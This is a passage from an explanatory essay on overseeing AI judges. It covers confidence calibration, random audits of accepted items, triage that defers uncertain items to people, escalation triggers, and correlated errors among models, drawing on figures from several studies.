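Li and colleagues found much less overlap on a set of hard reasoning, math and coding problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right verdict on 60 of the 75 items that Jev got wrong. These problems have definite answers, and GPT-6 Astra is much better at them than Jev. In the ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch used, some of the shared "errors" may come from the models sharing a view of what deserves a low score that the human raters didn't hold. Disagreement with a stronger model is therefore a good reason to review an item that has a definite answer, but agreement among similar models about the quality of an essay is weak evidence that they are right.

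### Doubt that a label would settle

An AI's confidence of 50% could reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty means the AI lacks information about how people would label an item, and a few human labels will reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty arises when people themselves differ, as the raters did over gold and silver necklaces. In such cases there may be no wrong answer, and more labels only confirm the split.

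In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (September 2026), Lail tried to separate the two for AI judges. The method treats the AI's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels, then adds any real ones. Suppose the AI predicts a 50–50 split on two items, and its prediction is worth five labels. One item has no human labels yet, and the other has ten, divided equally. Both look equally uncertain, but the evidence n is 5 labels for one and 15 for the other. In Lail's formula, when the predicted split is the same, the value of another label is proportional to

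1/(n + 1)²,

so a label on the first item is worth about seven times as much.

Lail first tested this with 500 imaginary three-sided dice, each weighted in a known way. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out, and stated its confidence. Lail measured the error by adding up the gaps between the predicted and true probabilities, which gives a number from 0 to 2.

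When the description of the die contained no information, the model's average confidence was 91% and its average error was 0.53. When the description revealed little more than that the die was weighted, the average error was almost the same, 0.54, but the average confidence was 0.4%. With a nearly complete description, the error fell to 0.007, but the confidence was only 15%. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (rank correlation +0.22), whereas a useful confidence figure would have a strongly negative correlation with error. The model may have used "confidence" in different senses for different descriptions, and dice are an unusual thing to judge.

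The second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The model predicted how their answers would divide. Its stated confidence averaged 90% and now correlated negatively with error, but only at −0.13. Lail then used several rules to choose a tenth of the items for more human labels, and totaled the error the new labels removed.

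| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
| --- | --- |
| Most ignorance, by Lail's method | 15.0 |
| Fewest human labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by total uncertainty or stated confidence was no better than choosing at random. Lail's method gained the most, but its lead over picking the items with the fewest labels could easily have been chance. The model was about equally familiar with all the sentence pairs, so they differed in little but the number of labels. The version Lail had planned as the main test removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over total uncertainty could also have been chance. This is early evidence from one model and one kind of prompt, but the fewest-labels rule is easy to adopt. If some items already have several human labels and others have none, it makes sense to start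 with those that have none.

### When the AI is confident and wrong

A confidence figure can work well on one kind of material and fail completely on another. Jev's confidence was a good guide for most of the tasks that Li and colleagues tried, with an AUROC of 0.88 for choosing the better of two ordinary chatbot answers and 0.83 for checking short answers against supplied evidence. They also gave Jev 200 general chatbot responses with no reference text, half of which people had marked as containing made-up content. Jev was right on 53.5% of these, barely better than chance, yet its average confidence was 91% and the AUROC was 0.498. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 did much the same, with 54% and 56% right and average confidence of 94% and 96%.

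Li and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University. The US standards agency NIST supported the research, and OpenAI, whose models were among those compared, provided credits for using them.

Some of the human labels may be wrong. In a different part of the same collection, the researchers rechecked 26 answers that both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had apparently misjudged, and found that 24 had faulty labels. But at least 75 of the 200 labels would have to be wrong to explain the whole gap between 91% and 53.5%.

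Confident errors do the most damage among items that nobody reviews. In the running example, the uneven plan gives all 100 minutes to the 30 riskier items and none to the 70 "safe" ones, which supposedly have a 2% risk. If the AI is wrong about the safe items more often than that, a reviewer who follows this plan will miss the extra errors.

| True error rate of the 70 "safe" items | Errors missed with equal time | Errors missed with the uneven plan |
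| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| 8% | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 11% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 12.7 | 15.2 |

If the true error rate among the safe items is p, the uneven plan misses all 70p of their errors and about 1.2 among the other items. An equal split gives each item one minute and misses 61% of all errors, or 0.61 × (70p + 7). The two plans miss the same number of errors when p is about 11%, which would mean nearly 8 errors among the safe items instead of the 1.4 the reviewer expected.

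So the AI can be wrong about five times as often as expected on the safe items before the reviewer would have done better to ignore its confidence figures. That margin is fairly comfortable, although the 48% error rate that Ding found among GPT-4.1's most consistent answers is far outside it. The plan also stops being the best one well before the error rate reaches 11%, because safe items are worth some review time once their risk passes 3.9%. At 11%, a reviewer who knew the true rate would spend about 37 seconds on each safe item and miss 8.1 errors in total.

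### Auditing items that got little or no time

The unexpected errors are all among the 70 less risky items, so the reviewer can't discover this problem by working through the 30 riskier ones. Someone has to pick a few of the 70 at random and check them thoroughly.

If the true error rate is q, the chance that k random audits all come back clean is (1 − q)^k. Once this is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence that the rate is lower than q. The number of clean audits needed for 95% confidence is therefore

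k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q.

It takes 26 clean audits to show that the error rate is below 11%, and 149 to show that it is below 2%. Lijo uses the same calculation to decide whether to stop checking an AI's drafts entirely. In the example with a cut-off of 0.85%, checking can stop only after 352 drafts have all been checked and found clean.

A single batch has only 70 safe items, so a certificate for 2% needs data from several batches. The batches must contain the same kind of work, judged by the same AI. Jev's results on text without references show that a good record on one kind of material may mean little for another.

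The audits must also be thorough, because an error that the auditor overlooks counts as a clean result. With a search time of 2 minutes, an audit needs about 6 minutes to find 95% of the errors. Spread over ten batches, 26 such audits would take about 16 of the 100 minutes in each batch, and the reviewer would miss about 0.4 more errors per batch among the riskier items. That seems a reasonable sacrifice to find out whether the plan works at all.

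Audits can find an error even when the plan is sound. If the safe items have a 2% error rate, 26 audits will find at least one error about 41% of the time. A reviewer can allow for this by planning 42 audits, which support a rate below 11% as long as no more than one finds an error. But the number has to be fixed in advance. A reviewer who plans 26 and extends to 42 only after finding an error gives the AI a second chance to pass, which raises the risk of certifying a rate below 11% when it is actually 11% from 5% to about 7%.

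### Estimating overall accuracy from selective reviews

People often want to estimate the AI's overall accuracy from the review results, but the error rate among reviewed items will be too high because reviewers mostly check the items more likely to be wrong. Suppose a reviewer thoroughly checks all 30 riskier items in the example and 7 of the 70 safe ones. On average they will find about 7.1 errors in 37 items, an error rate of 19%, while the true rate across all 100 items is 8.4%.

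Weighting each reviewed item by one divided by its chance of being selected corrects the estimate for uneven selection. Each safe item had a one-in-ten chance, so it stands for ten items. The expected 0.14 errors among the seven audited safe items become 1.4, and adding the 7 errors from the riskier items gives 8.4 in 100. This works only if every item has some chance of selection, since no weight can make up for a group that nobody checks. The estimate also becomes unstable if the chance is very small. With a one-in-ten chance, one error among the audited safe items adds ten to the batch's estimated error count.

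*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that makes these estimates steadier and chooses audits as items arrive one at a time. Every item has at least a minimum chance of an audit, and the chance is higher for items whose human label is harder to predict. The method learns how hard labels are to predict from earlier audits and doesn't rely on the AI's own confidence. It also predicts a human label for every item, audited or not, and uses the weighted audits to correct the average of those predictions. If the predictions are good, the corrections are small, and a single surprising audit moves the estimate less.

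The method also lets people check the results as often as they like and stop when the estimate is precise enough. For every possible value of the average, it tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The method therefore rules out any value whose gambler has done so. Stopping early or carrying on after a surprise weakened the guarantee in the 26 audits, but it doesn't here because the 5% limit covers the whole sequence of bets.

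Gao and colleagues tried this on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Their method needed about 870 human labels on average to narrow an estimate to a range ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. The guarantee depends on items continuing to come from the same source, so a new model or a new type of material means starting again.

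This method assigns more audits to ambiguous items than to clear ones, because the human label is hard to predict when people disagree. Like the Neyman rule, it suits estimating an average but not correcting individual items.

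## Sending only the uncertain items to people

Once the confidence figures have passed the tests above, the simplest way to use them is to set a threshold. If the AI's confidence is above the threshold, its judgment stands. Otherwise a person judges the item, and that answer replaces the AI's. Computer scientists call this selective prediction or learning to defer.

In the earlier examples, a reviewer looked for an error in the AI's work and left it alone if none turned up. Here the person starts afresh, and may do worse than the AI would have. Let d be the share of items that triage defers, a the AI's accuracy on those items, and h the people's accuracy on them. Compared with accepting everything from the AI, triage changes overall accuracy by

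d·(h − a).

Triage helps if people are more accurate than the AI on the deferred items. People who are less accurate overall can still be worth asking if their accuracy drops less than the AI's on the items it is unsure about.

In the running example, the AI is right on 98% of the 70 safe items, 85% of the next 20 and 60% of the 10 riskiest. Suppose a person judging alone would be right on 92%, 80% and 70% of the items in the same groups.

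| Items the person judges | Correct judgments out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 91.6 |
| The 10 riskiest | 92.6 |
| The 30 riskiest | 91.6 |
| All 100 | 87.4 |

Deferring the ten riskiest items to a person gains one correct judgment, but deferring the next 20 as well cancels that gain. The person is right less often than the AI on those 20 items, even though the AI is far from certain about them.

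Finding the threshold requires a sample of items with known answers that both the AI and people have judged. A program can then try every threshold on the sample and keep the one with the highest combined accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) did this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Their AI gave each photograph a score from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal. Uncertain scores fall in the middle of that range, so they used two thresholds and sent the photographs that scored between them to people. The program tried every pair of thresholds on a grid, with a cap on the share of photographs sent to people to represent the review budget.

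Bondi and colleagues settled on deferring 1% of the photographs to people. The AI was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred. They estimated that deferral would cut the time people spend on a month's photographs from 302 hours to at most about 3.

A threshold that performs best on one sample may do so partly by luck, so it's safer to measure the gain on items that weren't used to choose it.

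### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues applied a threshold to their 1,918 sentences, which came from answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference answer for each sentence was the majority view of three specially trained raters. The AI was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and an average of about 33 attempts remained after a program discarded the badly formatted ones. The most common verdict counted as the AI's answer, and agreement among the remaining attempts was the measure of its confidence.

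Then 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so people did worse overall on either figure.

With a threshold of 0.62, triage deferred 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the total. On these, the AI scored 60.5% and the human majority scored 71.3%. The formula gives a gain of 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points (about 30 more correct sentences), which is consistent with the combined accuracy of 89.3%.

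These figures imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, while people would have been right on about 82% of them. Both did worse on the uncertain sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell by 32 points and people's by only 11. The figures also imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 errors were in the sentences it kept, which nobody reviewed, so even perfect human judgments on the 280 uncertain sentences would have raised combined accuracy only to about 93.5%.

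Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 beat the AI alone, and so did human ratings that they collected later and combined at the same threshold.

### Evidence helped, verdicts misled

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They split new raters into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without the AI, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 deferred sentences, using individual ratings.

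| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| All of that plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is worked out from the other figures in its row.)

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing them might be worthwhile on a random selection of sentences, where the AI was wrong about one in eight. But triage selects the items on which the AI's conclusions are least reliable. The AI was wrong about two in five of the deferred sentences, and the losses cancelled most of the gains.

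Search results shown with selected quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by more than chance could easily explain. They apparently still helped when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them, perhaps because raters could draw their own. Search results without the quotations made almost no difference.

Showing a verdict with a confidence figure but no reasoning also caused over-reliance. This is odd because the confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, which the display described as low. A verdict on its own also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but that drop could have been due to chance. So over-reliance seems to come from showing a verdict with something to back it up, even if that is a low confidence figure.

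Raters over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts despite warnings that it could be wrong. In a separate test, raters still over-relied on them when they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each answer. These raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either, and may have ignored the display, which was twice as long as any other.

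Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings, about six per sentence, from people who saw the search results and quotations, and took majority votes. These votes were right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

Some of that improvement may have come from practice rather than the evidence. The new round was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% figure came from the original unaided raters. When a final wave compared practised raters with and without the evidence, its advantage nearly disappeared.

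| Who judged the 280 deferred sentences | Combined accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody (AI alone) | 87.7% |
| Original raters, no help | 89.3% |
| More practised raters, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Final wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Final wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Final wave, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

By the final wave, unaided individuals were right on 74.1% of the deferred sentences, up from 67.3%. Those who saw all of the AI's output scored only 70.0%, so help that had been roughly neutral was now harmful, probably because the raters had improved and the AI hadn't. Adopting an uncertain AI's verdict lowers a practised rater's accuracy more than a beginner's, because a beginner's own judgment is only slightly better than the AI's.

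The final wave is the fairer test of evidence's effect because all its groups worked at the same time and came from the same pool. Its results suggest that evidence helps practised raters by about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. For beginners, the six-point gain in individual accuracy is better supported than the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

### How much time triage saved

The original raters completed about 25.2 ratings an hour. At that rate, 5.5 ratings of all 1,918 sentences take about 419 hours. In the second wave, raters completed 14.2 ratings an hour because the sentences were harder, so 5.5 ratings of the 280 deferred sentences take about 108 hours. Triage therefore saved roughly three-quarters of the time, although it removed 85% of the sentences.

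This estimate is rough because the slower speed is an average over ten groups, nine of which had AI material to read, and every kind of help made raters slower. The average also covers all 611 sentences with confidence of 75% or less, not just the 280. If unaided raters could judge the deferred sentences as fast as the full set, they would need only about 61 hours. Either way, the saving applies only to later batches, because finding the threshold required human ratings of every sentence and reliable answers to compare them with.

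Triage got 30 more sentences right than the AI alone, but it took 108 hours, or 3.6 hours for each extra correct sentence, which is a long time. Most of that time went on asking five or six people about each deferred sentence. In the final wave, a single unaided rating per deferred sentence gave a combined accuracy of 89.7%. At that wave's average speed of 13 ratings an hour, this would take about 22 hours and gain about 38 sentences, or 34 minutes for each. Majority votes, with 3.6 ratings per sentence, raised the accuracy only to 90.3%. Using practised raters was a much better use of review time here than collecting extra votes from beginners.

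### Predicting how people will respond

Jain and colleagues ran a separate group for each kind of help. Testing every combination this way is impractical when there are many possible thresholds and many options for what to show people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to find the best combination from one set of measurements.

Suppose people have to decide whether statements are true, and the AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. Let V(x) be the share of statements people classify correctly when they see the figure x. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available for a statement is therefore

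W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}.

A person should decide if V(x) is the largest, and the AI should decide otherwise. When the AI's figure was 50%, people in the experiment were right 62% of the time and the AI alone would have been right half the time, so those statements should go to people. When the figure was 81%, people were right about 79% of the time, so the AI should decide. Averaging W(x) over all the statements gives the overall accuracy, provided people see the AI's figure on the statements sent to them.

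The shape of V also determines whether people should see the AI's figure. Suppose the figure is 24% for half of a set of statements and 81% for the other half. People who see the separate figures are right about 73% and 79% of the time, or 76% on average. If they see only the overall average of 52.5%, they are right about 63% of the time. Showing the exact figures is best whenever V curves upward like this (is convex). If people made so much less effort when the figure was confident that V curved downward instead, it would be better to show them something vaguer.

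All of this assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A figure of 70% must have the same effect whether the AI gave every statement 70% or gave half of them 50% and the other half 90%. This assumption is convenient but unlikely to be exactly true, so Agarwal and colleagues tested it.

The researchers used 41,969 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the statements without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities. In the first stage, 1,501 people each assessed 30 statements. They saw the AI's probability every time and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance to win another $20. They were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but they did better than the AI where it was uncertain and worse where it was confident. Based on the measured V, people should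 decide when the AI's probability is between 33% and 69%.

In the second stage, 2,000 new people each assessed eight statements under each of five policies. The predictions come from the first stage. The last column shows the average human time per statement, counting statements the AI decided as zero seconds.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
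| AI decides when confident, people see its figure on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest without its figure | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's figure | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded figures | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
| People decide everything without the AI's figure | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

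The predictions were good. The largest error, 1.6 points, was for people working entirely without the AI's figures. A likely reason is that, contrary to the assumption, statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people.

Triage without AI help took a third as much human time as the last policy and was nearly six points more accurate. Most of that accuracy came from the AI. Human review added 1.4 points compared with letting the AI decide everything, and took 16 seconds per statement, or about 19 minutes for each extra correct answer. That is less time than in the Google DeepMind study, but the tasks are different and people here spent less than a minute on each statement.

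In August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best policy with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o. The new policy still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and its estimated accuracy was only negligibly higher than the AI's alone. They didn't need new participants, since the method combines the old V with the new model's probabilities. The calculation assumes that people are as accurate on the statements the new model is uncertain about as they were on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. If the statements that remain uncertain are also harder for people, even the negligible gain may be an overestimate.

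### Less effort when the AI is confident

People put in less work when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's figure was 100% than when it was 50%. They were also less likely to click the search link or to report using outside sources.

This is partly sensible, because a reviewer with limited time should spend less of it on items with a low risk of error, and these people did so without being told to. Seeing the AI's figures also reduced the average time only slightly, from 48 to 45 seconds. To check whether the reduced effort mattered, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate people would have been using only what they had found out for themselves. That estimated accuracy fell by 2.7 points on statements where the AI's figure was below 25%, and hardly changed elsewhere.

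Too much faith in their own findings held people back more. When they rated a statement as certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. People overruled a confident AI because they overrated what they had found themselves, not because they especially distrusted it.

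Triage addresses both problems by sending people only the items the AI is uncertain about. On those items, its confidence is close to 50%, so people have little reason to relax or defer to the AI.

### Is AI help on deferred items worth giving?

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A probability of 55% gives them almost no information. Jain and colleagues found that beginners gained six points from search results and quotations, that practised raters got no clear benefit, and that the full display with verdicts ended up doing harm.

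I'd expect these results to fit together, because they concern different kinds of help.

Triage selects the items the AI is unsure about, so its opinion on them is of little use to reviewers. The material it has gathered can still save a beginner some searching. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o had no web access, so it could not provide such material.

The results for the wildlife photographs were similar. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. People were right 57.8% of the time when they saw the AI's prediction and 60.2% when they didn't. The drop in accuracy came from photographs the AI had got wrong, on which people who saw only the prediction scored 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

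A reasonable default is therefore to hide the AI's verdict on deferred items and to offer its sources to reviewers who are new to the work. Reading the sources takes time, so a fair comparison weighs their benefit against what reviewers could otherwise do with those minutes. This comparison needs repeating as reviewers gain experience.

### Do people change when they see only the hard items?

Researchers usually estimate the gain from triage by having people judge every item, then counting only their answers on the items that triage would have deferred. Jain and colleagues' 89.3% is such an estimate, because the original raters saw easy and hard sentences mixed together. These estimates may be wrong because people may behave differently when they know the AI has passed an item to them, or when they see only such items.

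*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with breathing failure. An AI estimated the likelihood of three possible causes. For some clinicians, it withheld all its wrong estimates and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model was deferring to them. Where estimates were withheld, these clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. The rate of unneeded treatment hardly changed. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. It was still higher than the 50% accuracy of clinicians who saw the wrong estimates.

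The clinicians may have taken a missing AI estimate as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed that it wasn't. The AI's estimates for the patient's other conditions, which they could still see, may also have distracted them from the missing one. That can't happen when triage defers a whole item. Experience may help, since the miss rate rose by only 2 points over working without AI among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group also contained more physicians, and Jabbour and colleagues didn't design the study to compare the two groups.

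Bondi and colleagues found the opposite effect. People who were told that the AI had deferred a photograph, but not shown its prediction, were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when there was no message. The researchers suggest that people took the message as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder.

Triage can also change the mix of categories that reviewers see. An AI that has seen few examples of a category tends to be unsure about items in it and defer them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained AI systems to sort social media posts and made one category rare in the training data. That category's share of the deferred posts rose from about half to about 90%. They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People given a very lopsided set were less accurate on the more common kind, whichever kind that was, than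 people given a more balanced set.

Pesenti and colleagues compare this to a student who has answered "B" five times in a row and starts to doubt the sixth "B". People expect a mix of answers and change correct ones to get it. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis, so it's less certain than the drop in accuracy itself. If it is right, telling reviewers what mix to expect should help. Agarwal and colleagues told people under the second policy in the table that 57% of the statements they would get were true, and accuracy was within 0.1 points of the prediction.

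Their calculations also show how much such expectations could matter. Under one policy, the AI would accept every statement it rates more than 58% likely to be true and send people the rest. The usual estimate, which assumes people behave as they did when they saw every statement, puts their accuracy on these at 61.2%. If they adjust to the lower share of true statements, the prediction is 65.3%. Agarwal and colleagues didn't run this policy.

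A day of only hard items might also tire reviewers more than a mixed one, though triage leaves them with far fewer items. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a study in which the share of cancers that radiologists caught fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings.

The measured changes go in both directions, and some are large compared with people's lead over the AI on deferred items, which triage depends on. In the Google DeepMind study, people beat the AI by 10.8 points on the deferred sentences. If seeing only those sentences had lowered their accuracy by 7 points, as it did for the clinicians, the overall gain would have shrunk from 1.6 points to about 0.6. A trial of triage should therefore give people only the items they would receive in practice, with the same on-screen message, and compare their accuracy with the AI's on those items.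 The random audits of accepted items would also give reviewers some easier items, but none of these experiments tested whether that keeps them more accurate.

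## Sending disputed items to slower review

Triage decides whether a person looks at an item, while escalation starts after a person or an AI has already judged it quickly. A trigger identifies the doubtful items, a slower reviewer judges them again, and a rule determines which answer is final.

To check an AI judge, *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI memory, had at least two people mark each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect. A majority vote settled disagreements, with a third annotator added when needed. When the first two annotators split, the third decides the result, so accuracy on those items depends entirely on how accurately that person judges them.

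### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a first pass takes one minute per item and is right 85% of the time. It flags 20% of the items, and on those it is right only 60% of the time. A second pass takes six minutes and gets 90% of the flagged items right. Then

average time = 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.2 minutes

accuracy = 85% + 0.2 × (90% − 60%) = 91%.

This is the same formula as for triage, except that the quick judgment replaces the AI's judgment and the slow reviewer replaces the person.

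| Items that get the second pass | Accuracy of slow review on them | Overall accuracy | Extra minutes per extra correct item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 85% | |
| The flagged 20% | 90% | 91% | 20 |
| The flagged 20% | 75% | 88% | 40 |
| A random 20% | 90% | 86% | 120 |

The last row slightly understates how well random selection would do, because a reviewer who gets 90% of the hard items right would probably do better on ordinary ones. At 97% reviewer accuracy, random selection would reach 87.4%, still well short of 91%.

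The first pass makes 15 errors per 100 items, 8 among the flagged items and 7 among the rest. Because the slow reviewer sees only the flagged items, even a perfect one would raise accuracy only to 93%. Raising it further requires a better first pass or a better trigger.

### What each trigger misses

| Trigger | Cost before any slow review | Errors it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two reviewers disagree | A second quick judgment of every item | Mistakes that both make |
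| Reviewer and AI disagree | One AI judgment per item | Mistakes the person shares with the AI or copies from it |
| Reviewer reports doubt | Almost nothing | Mistakes the reviewer feels sure about |
| AI's confidence is low | Little, if the AI has already judged the item | Mistakes the AI is confident about |

Self-reported doubt is easy to collect, so it makes sense to ask for it, but it can't be the only reason to send an item to slower review. People in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were often certain of wrong answers, and none of those answers would have gone to a second reviewer if doubt were the only criterion.

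Comparing the reviewer's verdict with the AI's works only if the reviewer answers before seeing the AI's verdict. The raters in the Google DeepMind study often adopted wrong verdicts they were shown. When that happens, the reviewer and the AI agree, so the comparison doesn't flag the item as disputed.

Using two human reviewers avoids this problem but doubles the cost of the first pass, and they can still make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 85% of yes-or-no items right, and a six-minute review then settles their disputes with 90% accuracy. The result depends on the correlation φ between their errors. It is 0 if a mistake by one reviewer makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. The second reviewer repeats a share of the first one's errors equal to

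0.15 + 0.85φ,

and those errors never reach slow review.

| Correlation of errors (φ) | Disputed items per 100 | Errors both make per 100 | Final accuracy | Minutes per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 95.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 15.3 | 7.4 | 91.1% | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 7.7 | 11.2 | 88.1% | 2.5 |

As the correlation rises, the reviewers agree more often, so the work takes less time, but the results get worse. Someone who tracked only the number of disputes would think the process was improving.

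### Errors that everyone shares

Two copies of the same AI are close to the bottom row. In *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 labeled segments of robot footage in place of two human annotators. Their errors had a correlation of 0.72. When one copy was wrong, the other was wrong 75% of the time, compared with 3.4% when the first was right. The paper concludes that requiring both to agree is close to using a single test.

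Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. They had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

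k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

With this correlation, adding more models would never bring the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Models from different companies shared errors almost as often as models from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

All nine models agreed on 319 of the pairs, and their answer was right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Sending every disputed pair to slow review would therefore have covered about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would have meant reviewing two-thirds of the pairs. On the remaining 29 errors, all nine models gave the same wrong answer, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so the error rates and the share of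 disputed items are higher than they would be on ordinary material.

People seem to make less similar mistakes than AI models do. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the models, though this treats the annotators as interchangeable. A second person is therefore probably a better source of useful disputes than a second AI, but costs more.

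Escalating only the items on which an AI has low confidence also misses shared errors. Li and colleagues used the AI judge Jev for the quick pass and GPT-6 Astra for the slow one. With a threshold fixed in advance, they escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. With a cut-off of 90% confidence, 19% of Jev's errors on ordinary pairs and 11% on a harder set would not be escalated. Among Jev's verdicts with at least 90% confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was.

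Jev reported 100% confidence on 2,332 items. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of them. Both scored 97.8%, so they shared about 50 apparent errors, and sending all 2,332 items to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of those errors. Some of the apparent errors are probably due to faulty labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch gained less from escalation between AIs. With Jev as the first stage and cheaper language models as the second, escalation beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. The second-stage models were most likely to repeat Jev's errors where Jev was most confident, and escalation doesn't send those verdicts to the second stage. The combination still saved money, matching the best of the language models for less than half the cost on seven of nine sets of items. The difference from Li and colleagues' result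 makes sense, because a second stage helps only by correcting the first stage's errors, which GPT-6 often did on problems with definite answers.

None of the four triggers finds an error that everyone makes with confidence. Random audits of unflagged items can find such errors if the auditor checks something the others didn't, such as the original source when everyone else has read a summary.

### Who has the final word

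When a human grader and AI judges disagree about a proof, neither always accepting the human's grade nor always accepting the AI's looks like a good rule. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined proofs that three AI judges all passed and the human grader failed, or the reverse. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 regraded 40 of these without seeing any earlier grades, and agreed with the AI judges on 18. GPT-5.5 may share some of the judges' weaknesses, and the paper treats the figure only as a sign that most of these disputes aren't clear-cut AI mistakes.

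Many of the disputes arose because the AI judges could give a proof only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Of the 45 proofs that they passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. If a proof was mostly correct but had a gap, an AI judge had to round its grade to 1 or 6, and 6 was a pass. Allowing the missing grades would take less work than having an expert reread the proofs.

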